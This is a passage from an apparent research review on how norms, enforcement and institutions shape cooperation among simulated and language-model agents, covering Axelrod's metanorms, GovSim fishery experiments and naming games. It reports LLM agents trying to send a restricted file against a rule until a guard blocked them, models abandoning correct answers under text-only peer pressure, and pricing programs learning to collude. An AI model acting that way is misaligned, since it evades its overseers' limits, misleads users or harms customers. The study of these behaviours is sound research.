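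However, the speed of the decline also depends on how alike the agents are. In a fleet whose boats have different profits and different estimates of the risk, incentive-driven compliance would fall gradually as one boat after another lost its incentive to comply. Compliance among norm-followers could collapse all at once if they all gave up on the norm at the same level of violation. So an observer can't infer the boats' motives from the speed of the decline alone.

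Conte and Castelfranchi also used "incentive" more narrowly than Opp does, to mean extra utility from outside the agent, such as a fine or a reward. Opp counts a guilty conscience as well, and could accept the whole prediction by saying that the norm-followers have an incentive that inspectors can't take away. The prediction is about whether internal or external incentives remain more effective when inspectors are unreliable.

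### Norm-followers among cheaters

Conte and Castelfranchi had earlier built a simulation in which nobody punishes anyone, so it can't test their prediction, but it shows what norm-followers lose by obeying among agents that don't. Fifty agents live on a ten-by-ten grid with 25 items of food. Each agent starts with a strength of 40, loses 1 with every move and gains 20 from every item it eats. Eating takes time, and meanwhile a neighbour can attack the eater and, if it is stronger, take the food. The attacker and the eater each lose 4 in an attack.

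The agents follow one of three strategies. Blind agents attack any neighbour that is eating. Strategic agents attack only neighbours no stronger than themselves. Normative agents respect a finder-keeper norm, under which food that appears next to an agent belongs to that agent and the others leave it alone. In the original results from 1995, each averaged over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds, groups in which everyone used the same strategy ended up as follows:

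| Everyone's strategy | Average strength | Spread of strength (standard deviation) | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

The all-normative group was the strongest, the most equal and the least violent. Attacks are wasteful because both sides lose strength and the food only moves from one agent to another. But when half the agents were normative and half strategic, the normative agents had an average strength of 2,634, compared with 5,897 for the strategic agents. The normative agents left other agents' food alone, while the strategic agents took food from them.

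Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) let the norm-followers remember which agents had cheated them and stop respecting those agents' property. This raised the norm-followers' average to 3,764, still far below the cheaters' 5,973. When norm-followers also told each other whom they had caught, the gap nearly closed, with norm-followers averaging 4,734 and cheaters 4,968.

In *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, Saam and Harrer (1999) rebuilt the model with agents that act one after another instead of all at once. They got the same ranking for uniform groups, with normative agents at 7,405, strategic ones at 5,962 and blind ones at 4,848. They then let pairs of agents die and pass on their combined strength to two children. Because respect for property protects the existing distribution, its effect on inequality depended on how the inheritance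 was divided. If the children inherited equal shares, the normative group was again the most equal. If one child got 90% and the other 10%, it became the least equal, with a standard deviation of 11,392 compared with 7,662 for blind agents.

In another version, Saam and Harrer let norm-followers punish the attackers they saw. Each time, the punisher lost 4 and the attacker lost 6. Norm-followers also paid a regular tax that was shared among everyone, and agents that punished gained power, which brought them larger portions of food. Norm-followers did slightly better than blind agents (3,717 against 3,437) but much worse than strategic ones (2,086 against 6,195). Saam and Harrer consider this version incomplete because power only accumulates. It is also hard to tell how much the punishment contributed, since so many things changed at once.

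Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, found a way for norm-followers to win. In Hales's version, every agent visibly belongs to a group, and a single attack on an owner gives the attacker's whole group a bad reputation. Norm-followers can then protect themselves against cheaters that have not yet cheated anyone. The table gives average strengths in populations that were half norm-followers and half strategic agents, in which the norm-followers shared what they knew:

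| What reputations apply to | Norm-followers | Strategic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 3,880 | 4,317 |
| Ten groups with members chosen at random | 3,820 | 4,286 |
| Ten groups, each all of one kind | 4,370 | 3,906 |
| Two groups, each all of one kind | 4,559 | 3,730 |
| Two groups, after one agent from each swaps places | 3,993 | 4,146 |

A single swap is enough to undo the advantage. The strategic agent among the norm-followers soon gives them all a bad reputation, and agents that are treated as cheaters see their attackers as cheaters too. Reputations in this model never recover, so before long every agent behaves strategically. Fishing agents that judged each other by manufacturer would run the same risk if one owner reprogrammed a boat.

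The norm-followers in these simulations are not obedient in Castelfranchi's own sense because, as Saam and Harrer point out, the norm is built into them as a constraint they can't decide to break. The simulations compare the agents' behaviour, not their motives. They also don't let agents switch strategies or weaker strategies die out, so they measure what agents lose by following a norm but don't show whether norm-following would persist despite that loss.

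### Agents that internalise norms

EMIL-I-A, an agent design from 2015, at first complies with a norm only if it thinks punishment is likely enough, but can come to follow the norm automatically. The agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for how prominent the norm is among its neighbours. Unpunished violations lower the score. A penalty that comes with a message about the broken norm raises it, and counts three times as much as a penalty without one. When the score reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it stops calculating and follows the norm automatically. It goes back to calculating if the score drops to 0 and a rival norm has become more prominent.

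EMIL-I-A's designers tested it in a simulated online market with 50 agents. Sharing a service kept an agent from doing anything else for a while, so each agent would prefer to use others' services and never share its own. Some of the agents were EMIL-I-A agents, and the others learned by trial and error which actions paid best. The trial-and-error learners asked for services but did not share them, and the proportion of successful transactions rose with the number of EMIL-I-A agents. If no agent knew the norm at the start, none ever recognised it, but five informed agents out of 50 were enough for others to begin recognising it.

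The comparison is not quite fair, because EMIL-I-A agents punished violators regardless of what they lost by doing so, while the self-interested agents never punished anyone. Some of the extra cooperation may have come from punishment rather than internalisation. A better test would include agents that punish violators but still decide whether to comply by calculating their own gain. The design also makes internalised norms depend on enforcement in the long run, since unpunished violations lower the score. If inspectors disappeared, these agents might still give up the norm, only more slowly than self-interested agents.

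EMIL-I-A's designers decided how many agents could internalise norms. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) examines whether such agents would spread if they started out rare. In its simulations, an internaliser does whatever most of its group does, even if it would gain by doing otherwise and nobody is watching. Agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to produce a larger benefit for their group. The group withholds the benefit from anyone it catches not contributing. But half of all actions go unobserved, and before deciding, each agent knows how likely it is to be seen. Groups compete with each other, and successful agents leave more offspring.

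Internalisers made up between almost none and a third of the population, depending on the conditions. They still raised cooperation substantially, most of all when they were only about 10% of the population, mainly because the other agents cooperated more. Internalisers made cooperation more likely to spread where there had been very little, and helped it last longer once it had spread. They also pushed groups to extremes. If 60% of one group cooperates and 40% of another does, copying the majority moves the first towards full cooperation and the second towards none. Competition between groups then acts on larger differences.

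A few internalisers can persist and have a large effect, which partly answers the objection that obedience would not survive among agents that earn more by breaking the rules. But Odouard and colleagues define internalisation as conformity, and a conformist boat in a fleet that ignores its quota would ignore it too. An agent that obeyed the written quota in that fleet would be the only one doing so, and the model doesn't show that such an agent would last.

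### A written rule and a guard

With language-model agents, researchers can compare a rule that is only written down with a mechanism that enforces it. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a task involving a restricted file. The agent could use a specialist in its own organisation or one elsewhere, who often offered a higher payoff but was not allowed to receive the file without approval. In one condition, the agent's instructions explained the rule in detail but nothing enforced it, and the agent did not try to break it in any of 384 trials. In another, a guard program checked each action against the file's original restrictions. It blocked attempted violations in 51 of 384 trials, and none succeeded.

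The agents with the written rule faced no penalty, so fear of punishment can't explain why they complied. That counts against the idea that agents always need an external incentive, but it doesn't show that they obeyed in Castelfranchi's sense, because training might produce the same behaviour without any recognition of authority. The 51 attempts are not good evidence of disobedience. A blocked agent could try something else, so an attempt had almost no consequences, and its instructions explained the rule in much less detail.

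The tasks were also artificial and short, with at most six actions, and only one agent in each trial made decisions. The comparison used four models, none of them among the strongest now available. Although there were no violations in 384 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean many violations a day in a system that handles thousands of files daily.

### Contracts that cannot cover every case

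Even perfect enforcement may not be enough if nobody can write a rule that fits every situation. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't distinguish between all the circumstances that matter.

Suppose that half of all seasons are weak and half are good, and that the crews can tell which is which but the harbour can't. In a weak season the boats play the quota game, where restraint means landing 10 tonnes and overuse means landing 20. In a good season fish are plentiful, so a boat gets 4 from landing 20 tonnes and 2.5 from landing 10, whatever the other does. The best plan is to land 10 tonnes in weak seasons and 20 in good ones, for an average of 3.5 per boat. But the harbour has to set the same fine for every season, and no single fine produces this plan. An expected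 fine above 2 protects the stock in weak seasons but also holds the boats to 10 tonnes in good ones, which lowers the average to 2.75. With an expected fine below 2, at least one boat overfishes in weak seasons.

Huang and colleagues call a set of circumstances "incontractible" if the mechanism can't distinguish between them and no single combination of actions is best in all of them. They show that if, under every mechanism, there are some circumstances where none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents, then no mechanism can achieve the maximum expected total payoff.

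The theorem follows almost immediately from that condition, because agents that play an equilibrium won't reach the best outcome if that outcome is not an equilibrium. Its importance depends on how often the condition holds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails when contracts can cover everything. The harbour could also ask both crews what kind of season it is, using one of the schemes economists have designed to reward honest answers. If the scheme worked, the season would no longer be hidden. The two published abstracts of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* differ on how general the result is, since one rules out any "realistic" mechanism and the other any "common" one.

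The proposed remedy is to build prosocial agents, which care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Such an agent maximises

*V* = *u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and λ is a number that says how much weight it gives to that sum. In the quota game, restraint against a boat that restrains itself is worth 3 + 6λ and overuse is worth 5 + 5λ, so the agent restrains itself if λ is above 2. That amounts to valuing the other boat's payoff at more than two-thirds of its own. In a good season the same agent lands 20 tonnes, because this helps it and harms nobody. Two such boats would therefore follow the best plan without any fine.

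Anderson describes experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which some people acted as firms and others as workers, under contracts the firms could only partly enforce. Firms offered more than the enforceable amount of work was worth, and workers responded by working harder than they had to, though less hard than the firms had asked.

Huang and colleagues tested their idea with language models on GovSim, the shared-resource benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite. Prosocial agents earned more in total, overused the resource less and sustained it longer than selfish ones, under every type of contract and with every model tested. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an added instruction to maximise the group's welfare made the agents prosocial. The experiment therefore also depended on the models' willingness to follow instructions,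 which *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found unreliable. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise doubts that such prompting will remain effective against real incentives and as models become more capable.

Opp could accept this argument against relying on external incentives alone, since concern for others is just one more preference. But the argument doesn't support obedience. An obedient boat with a written limit of 10 tonnes would land 10 tonnes even in good seasons and earn 2.75 on average, the same as under a large fine. When the rule is wrong for the circumstances, following it faithfully doesn't help. An agent has to understand what the rule is for, which Castelfranchi's obedient agents don't need to do.

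Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. A boat with a λ of 3 restrains itself even if its partner overfishes, because this raises the total from 2 to 5, but all 5 go to the partner. Huang and colleagues therefore want ways to certify to other agents that an agent is cooperative. An owner would profit from a certified boat that overfished in secret, so somebody would have to keep checking the boats after certifying them.

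## Whether norms can emerge without a designer

A fishing fleet with no harbour authority has nobody to set quotas, certify boats or collect fines. A norm of restraint may still emerge if each boat adjusts to what the others do and how they react. By contrast, a designer chooses a social law before the system starts. Researchers have studied emergent norms in simulations since the 1980s, and more recently among language models. Norms emerged in many of these experiments, but the experimenters often built in part of what was needed, such as a readiness to punish.

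### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential simulation of this kind in 1986. It has 20 agents, and each gets one chance per round to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Every other agent sees the defection with probability *S*, which varies at random between 0 and 1. The potential defector knows *S* before deciding. A witness can punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the witness loses 2.

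An agent's strategy consists of two traits. The agent defects if its *boldness* is higher than *S*, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its *vengefulness*. After every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations change the copies' traits.

Punishment deters defection as long as the other agents are willing to punish. In this simulation, an agent's success depends on its score relative to the others. A defection puts the defector 4 points ahead, because it gains 3 and the others lose 1 each. If all 19 others punish every defection they see, the defector loses 171*S* on average and each of the others loses 2*S*, so the defector's relative score falls by 169*S*. Defection therefore leaves the defector ahead only if *S* is below 4/169, or about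 2.4%.

But punishing lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 while everyone shares the benefit, so agents that leave punishment to others do better. Vengefulness falls, boldness rises and the norm collapses. Ullmann-Margalit's account of sanctions had the same problem. Axelrod's five runs, of 100 generations each, ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

Axelrod then allowed agents to punish witnesses who had failed to punish a defector. The punished agent again lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. The same trait, vengefulness, determined how readily an agent punished both defectors and these witnesses. Axelrod called the norm of punishing such witnesses a *metanorm*. In all five runs with the metanorm, agents came to comply with the original norm, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

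Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's program and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which no computer available to Axelrod could have done. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's own success undermines it. When boldness is low, agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see. If the 18 remaining agents are fully vengeful, a witness who ignores a defection can expect to lose 18 × *S* × 9, or 162*S*, but avoids the loss of 2 that comes from punishing. Ignoring the defection therefore gives the witness a higher payoff whenever *S* is below about 1.2%. And if nobody defects for a while, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's payoff, so it can drift downwards by chance until the next bold agent goes unpunished.

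Galan and Izquierdo also changed the model's details one at a time:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | The norm collapses much sooner and rarely recovers. |
| Punishing negligent witnesses costs both sides a tenth as much | The norm collapses quickly. |
| A defector gains 10 instead of 3 | The norm holds in almost all runs. |
| Agents reproduce by winning contests between random pairs | The norm collapses quickly and almost always stays that way. |

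In the third result, vengefulness stays high even though a greater temptation would be expected to weaken the norm. When defection pays 10, agents will risk being seen up to about 6.5% of the time (11/169). This sustains vengefulness because witnesses then see more defections, and those who look away are more likely to be caught.

The second change arguably makes the model more realistic. People may criticize a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom criticize the others for staying silent. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 in a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. *An analysis of norm emergence in Axelrod's model* likewise found that the level of mutation and the method of reproduction significantly affect whether the norm collapses.

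Metanorms can thus sustain a norm for a long time, but a designer couldn't rely on them without knowing much about how the agents learn and what they stand to lose. The result also depends on Axelrod's assumption that a single trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing witnesses who let defection pass. Galan and Izquierdo think that if the two could vary separately, agents that avoided the losses from enforcement would outcompete the rest. Axelrod therefore assumed part of what needed explaining.

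### Conventions learned from encounters

Agents that only need to match each other's choices don't need punishment. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the example of assembly robots that have worked in a factory for five years when new parts arrive. Either of two widgets will hold the parts together, but if two robots choose different ones, they do much worse when they have to join their parts. The designer could not have told the robots which widget to use, because neither existed when the robots were built, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

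Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a rule called highest cumulative reward. Each agent adds up the payoffs from each of its two actions over its recent encounters and switches if the other action has the higher total. The agent doesn't need to recognise its partners or know anything about the population. For a game where matching scores 1 and failing to match scores -1, they prove that agents who meet in random pairs will eventually reach a convention with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that once they reach it they will never leave it.

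No rule that relies only on an agent's own history can guarantee agreement among *n* agents in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* encounters. Agents meet at random, so some that started with the wrong action will wait a long time for an encounter. In simulations with 100 agents, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to that limit. Agents sometimes did better by forgetting, because old payoffs reflect what other agents used to do. In 4,000 trials of 800 encounters each, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 trials with full memories, and in 3,298 when they erased their records each time they switched actions.

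The proof also covers some social dilemmas, including the quota game if we subtract 2 from every payoff and let a fleet of boats play it in random pairs. Two boats that both show restraint then get 1 each, and two that both overuse get −1 each. A boat that overuses alone gets 3, and its partner gets −2. When most boats overuse, a boat's total payoff from overuse falls until it switches to restraint. Once all the boats show restraint, every encounter adds 1 to each boat's total for restraint, so no boat tries overuse again.

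This is weak support for emergent cooperation. The boats keep showing restraint only because their rule never leads them to experiment, and a single boat with a better learning method would discover that overuse yields a payoff of 3. Subtracting 2 from the payoffs does not change the game-theoretic analysis, but it is essential here. With the original payoffs, mutual overuse yields 1, so boats that all overused would go on doing so forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their result depends on which payoffs count as negative. They also found that cooperation emerged too slowly in practice for the rule to be of much use in producing it.

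Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, likewise have each agent learn from encounters with many different partners, which they call social learning. Boats that keep changing partners need an arrangement that works with everybody, whereas two boats that always met each other could settle on a private one. Sen and Airiau focus on games with several equally good solutions, and they vary the population size, the learning methods and the number of social groups. They say that norms that arise from below are typically more self-enforcing than laws imposed from above. That is plausible for conventions, where agents want to match, but agents in the quota game have no such incentive.

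### Copying others and recognising norms

Imitation can make a population uniform without making it better off. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) compares agents that only copy their neighbours with agents that can recognise a norm.

The agents move about a grid and colour the cells they stand on red, black or grey. Each tries to match its neighbours and to avoid interfering with the colours already present. Red and black interfere strongly with each other, while grey interferes mildly with either. If an agent can see four red cells, three black and two grey, using red would cause interference of 7.5, black 9.5 and grey 5.25.

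Some of the agents can also recognise norms, using part of EMIL-A, the design from which EMIL-I-A later developed. If such an agent receives a message that one *must* use grey, it stores this as a possible norm. It believes in the norm only after seeing enough agents comply. A boat that worked this way would not accept a quota just because somebody announced it, and it would not mistake a common catch of 18 tonnes for a norm if nobody had said that boats ought to land 18.

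Cecconi and colleagues ran each version 30 times. When no agent could recognise norms, the whole grid ended up one colour, which was sometimes red or black. As the proportion of norm-recognisers rose, the number of grey cells increased, and more of the runs ended with two colours, one of which was always grey. The researchers conclude that imitation is enough for coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, but not for problems where some solutions are better than others.

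The norm-recognisers also sent messages, so some of the difference may come from the extra communication rather than from recognising norms. The messages could prescribe any of the three colours, so it isn't clear why recognising norms should favour grey.

### Learning to punish

In Axelrod's game, agents inherit their readiness to punish. Researchers can study how agents learn to punish and to avoid punishment by using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at once by trial and error. In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents gathered berries, including one poisonous kind. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting their illness with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry more successfully when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it.

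Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry, and the group's results improved. The second taboo gave agents more violations to punish, and so more practice at enforcement. Because agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish, this practice also helped them avoid the poisonous berry. A fishery might benefit in the same way from a trivial rule about how boats display their numbers, if enforcing it taught crews to watch each other. But a pointless rule also has drawbacks, and agents that already knew how to punish would gain less from the practice.

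The experimenters chose both taboos in that study, but Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) let the agents settle what deserved punishment. Each agent could see every act of punishment in the group and learned from these to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. Once a few agents began to punish the same behaviour, others joined them, because each agent had a motive to punish in line with the group. This bandwagon effect stabilised the norm, whose content was emergent even though that motive was built in.

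In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) doubt that agents will usually see enough punishment to learn this way, since much of it happens in private. A boat might see only two or three fines in a season, too few to work out the fleet's norms on mesh sizes, night fishing and undersized fish. It would be easier to find out whose rules the fleet follows and consult those rules.

### Finding out which authority a group follows

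Punishment can turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, because agents that are willing to punish still have to agree on what to punish. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that legal institutions provide this agreement by publicly classifying acts as punishable or not. Sarkar and colleagues treat this classification as the signal in a correlated equilibrium. If everyone else punishes according to one authority's declarations, an agent gains nothing by using its own classification.

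A newcomer to a community may find several authorities, some of which nobody obeys. Sarkar and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 a "normative module" for identifying which ones the community obeys. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the community and each authority would criticise the act. It gives more weight to authorities whose judgments match the community's.

They tested the module in a simulated village called Skymeadow, where one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The villagers followed fixed programs, while the newcomer, an agent with or without the module, was told only to be a good citizen. In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers present, the agent with the module almost stopped picking apples, while the agent without it kept picking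 many. With only one villager present, even the agent with the module often followed the chieftain. In a second experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all followed one who called for apples. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on them.

These experiments are small, with three repetitions of each trial, and they don't show a norm emerging. The villagers had already settled which chieftain to follow, and they lost nothing by criticizing. The module instead addresses how an agent joins an established group. It would have helped the newcomer in the fishery with a written limit of 20 tonnes and a customary limit of 25. The agent also learns whom to obey solely by predicting criticism, so it can't tell a legitimate authority from the leader of a cartel.

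### Conventions among language models

Language models allow experimenters to study emergence without programming a learning rule. Anagnou and Salge review several such experiments. In one, by Ashery and colleagues (2025), a population of 24 language-model agents plays a naming game. The program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters and is told to earn as many points as it can, but not that it belongs to a population.

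The populations reliably settled on a shared name without central coordination. The winning name varied from run to run, though populations strongly favored some names. Individual agents did not have this bias, and it differed between models.

The naming game is well known in the literature on conventions, and in 2025 Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that models may recognise such games and reproduce the outcomes described in their training data. This could explain why the agents try to coordinate. It is less able to explain how 24 agents reach the *same* name, because an agent that knows populations converge still needs its five remembered encounters to predict which name will win. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the models discovered conventions for themselves, but not the claim that a population of them can form one.

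Anagnou and Salge are concerned instead that the prompt states the payoffs. Formal models had long predicted that agents rewarded for matching would develop a convention. The experiment confirms that language models behave like such agents, but it doesn't show what they would do without a score to maximise.

A follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026) tested how population size affects which convention emerges. They used pairs of competing words and four models, and simulated large populations with agents that chose words at the rates measured in the models. Interaction could strengthen a preference that individual agents already had, reverse it, or create one where they had none. The collective preference grew stronger as the population grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending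 on the model and the words. A developer who tests a few dozen agents may therefore see several conventions, then find that a deployment with thousands always produces the same one.

### Cooperation and punishment among language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2025) tested whether cooperation would develop over generations. Twelve copies of one model played 12 rounds of a game in which each decided how much to give to another. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After each game the more successful half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their strategies.

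Over ten generations, giving rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and wasted their resources. All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the same game led to different norms in different models, and results also varied between runs of a single model, apparently because small initial differences grew over time.

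In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), language-model agents also developed Axelrod's metanorms, punishing those who failed to punish cheats. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and very vengeful, two of ten runs ended with almost everyone cheating, and agents that punished cheating were themselves punished. The researchers think the other agents treated such punishment as disrupting order.

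Axelrod's program allowed agents to punish only defectors and witnesses who failed to punish them, which ruled out norms against cooperating. Agents that decide for themselves whom to punish can enforce such norms just as well as cooperative ones. A fishing fleet, for example, might punish boats that stay under the quota. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects.

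### When a regularity is a norm

If cheating can be as stable as honesty, researchers need some way to decide which regularities count as norms. Anagnou and Salge, who look for norms in behaviour before asking about the agents' minds, offer three tests:

1. **Regularity.** Does the behaviour become more uniform across the population?
2. **Social maintenance.** If agents lose the means to reward or punish each other, does the uniformity disappear? If it persists, it counts only if agents in the same community used to maintain it.
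3. **Multiple equilibria.** When the experimenter runs the system many times under similar conditions, do different runs settle on different behaviour?

If every boat lands its fish at the only deep harbour on the coast, the regularity fails the second test because the coastline explains it. For agents to maintain a regularity socially, they must be able to affect one another, act as though something matters to them, and be able to help or harm each other in that respect. A fine, for example, works only on an agent that acts as though it dislikes paying.

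The race for speed in financial trading passes the first two tests but fails the third. When a price changes, the fastest firm takes the profit, so each firm's speed costs its rivals money. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Without competitors, no firm would pay for such speed. But no market settles on a slower pace, because firms cannot punish a fast rival and the first to invest in more speed would win. Anagnou and Salge call this "social scaffolding", meaning that the firms maintain the behaviour but the structure of their interaction allows only one outcome. If the exchange executed orders in frequent batches, the race would end.

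Learned price collusion passes all three tests. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. If the programs couldn't react to each other, price cuts would go unpunished and the high prices should collapse. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs arrived at different prices, depending on the history of their interactions.

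Both cases begin as something like a prisoner's dilemma. Only the pricing programs have several stable outcomes, because they can punish each other and the trading firms can't. The quota game also gains several stable outcomes when boats meet repeatedly. Restraint maintained by the grim strategy would pass the tests too, although Crawford and Ostrom would call it a shared strategy rather than a norm.

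The naming game is harder to classify. Anagnou and Salge hold that its agents maintain the convention socially, because agents that fail to match lose points. Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, would call it a convention and not a norm. On their definition, breaking a convention has only natural consequences, whereas breaking a norm risks punishment by others. When two agents in the game choose different names, both lose 50 points, and neither intends to punish the other.

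The third test also gives an awkward result for the large populations that Flint and colleagues simulated. Above the threshold, every run ends with the same word, so the convention fails the test, although the same word would pass in a smaller population. In some of these cases, the other word would be equally stable if the population started with it. Lewis's definition would count both as conventions, because it requires only that people would want to follow an alternative if nearly everyone else did, not that they would ever arrive at it. His definition is better for judging whether a change is possible, while the test is more useful to a developer who wants to predict what a new population will do.

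Some regularities in the behavior of a group of language models come from outside the group. In a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models often abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. These participants existed only as text and could not reward or punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity", because social pressure maintained it only among the people whose writing the models copied. If the participants were real agents that could respond to disagreement, the copied habit might become the basis of a norm.

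Deployed agents will rarely have a stated score to maximise. A company may tell a purchasing agent to get a good deal while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and no payoff table specifies how it will balance the two. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of such systems with the channels between agents cut, to see which regularities persist. They also recommend comparing models before and after fine-tuning to find out which stage of training produced a tendency.

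Haynes and colleagues propose that designers detect emerging norms, judge whether they are beneficial, and then encourage or discourage them. They warn that social norms can be harmful and hard to change deliberately. Army officers, for example, once fought duels to defend their honour although the law forbade it. Judging whether a norm is beneficial is also difficult when the agents belong to different owners. Colluding sellers would consider their own pricing norm beneficial, but their customers would want someone other than the sellers to judge it.

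## Which institutions sustain cooperation among language-model agents

Designers who don't want to depend on whatever norms emerge can give agents an institution from the start, such as a contract, a mediator or a system of fines. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such institutions on language-model agents. Most of the evidence favours institutions that make cheating impossible over those that punish it afterwards. But the experiments are small, and one of the clearest successes came from fines.

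### A fishery with nothing but talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the shared-resource benchmark on which many of these experiments build. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, then learns what the others took and discusses it with them. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. From a full lake, the five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month without reducing the stock. The pasture and pollution scenarios use the same arithmetic.

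An agent in a well-managed fishery would catch 120 tons over a 12-month run. Agents built on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Haiku and some other models averaged 20 tons because together they emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs (five runs in each of three scenarios). Discussion among agents reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did also helped.

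Talking did little to protect the agents against a newcomer. When a fifth agent that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded it to take less, but they could not fine it or shut it out. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. The benchmark therefore measured competence as well as willingness to cooperate, and newer models might do better without any institution.

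### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports experiments with a successor to GovSim in which agents create their own institutions by proposing laws as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows voters the effects. If a majority approves the law, the software executes it in every later round.

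Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm compared fisheries with and without lawmaking under three conditions, using eight models and five runs of each, or 40 runs per version:

| Sustainable catch (the five agents need 35) | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
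| Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row may be due to chance, since it loses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the poorest fishery, the agents had to build up savings early or shrink the group, because 28 units feed only four agents. They often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Across all three conditions, laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those passed.

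Rehm then put different versions of one expulsion law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when it would expel an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. It passed 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round, so the preview showed no one being expelled. The delayed version also passed more often when voters saw the full program instead of a summary (35% against 4%). In that case, 80% of their explanations of votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference.

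Rehm counts a community as surviving if nobody starves, even if it has expelled members. A common treasury of 100 units raised survival in the poorest fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting achieved the same survival rate, but always by shrinking the group. The agents had a say in their own rules, as Ostrom recommends, but this did little for them when the lake could not feed everyone.

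The results come from one kind of fishery with five agents, and they are sensitive to wording. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after one about self-interest.

### Mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares four ready-made arrangements. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, played four social dilemmas in every combination, three times each. They were told to maximise their own points. Under repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they meet new partners and see what each partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how the partner's past partners behaved.

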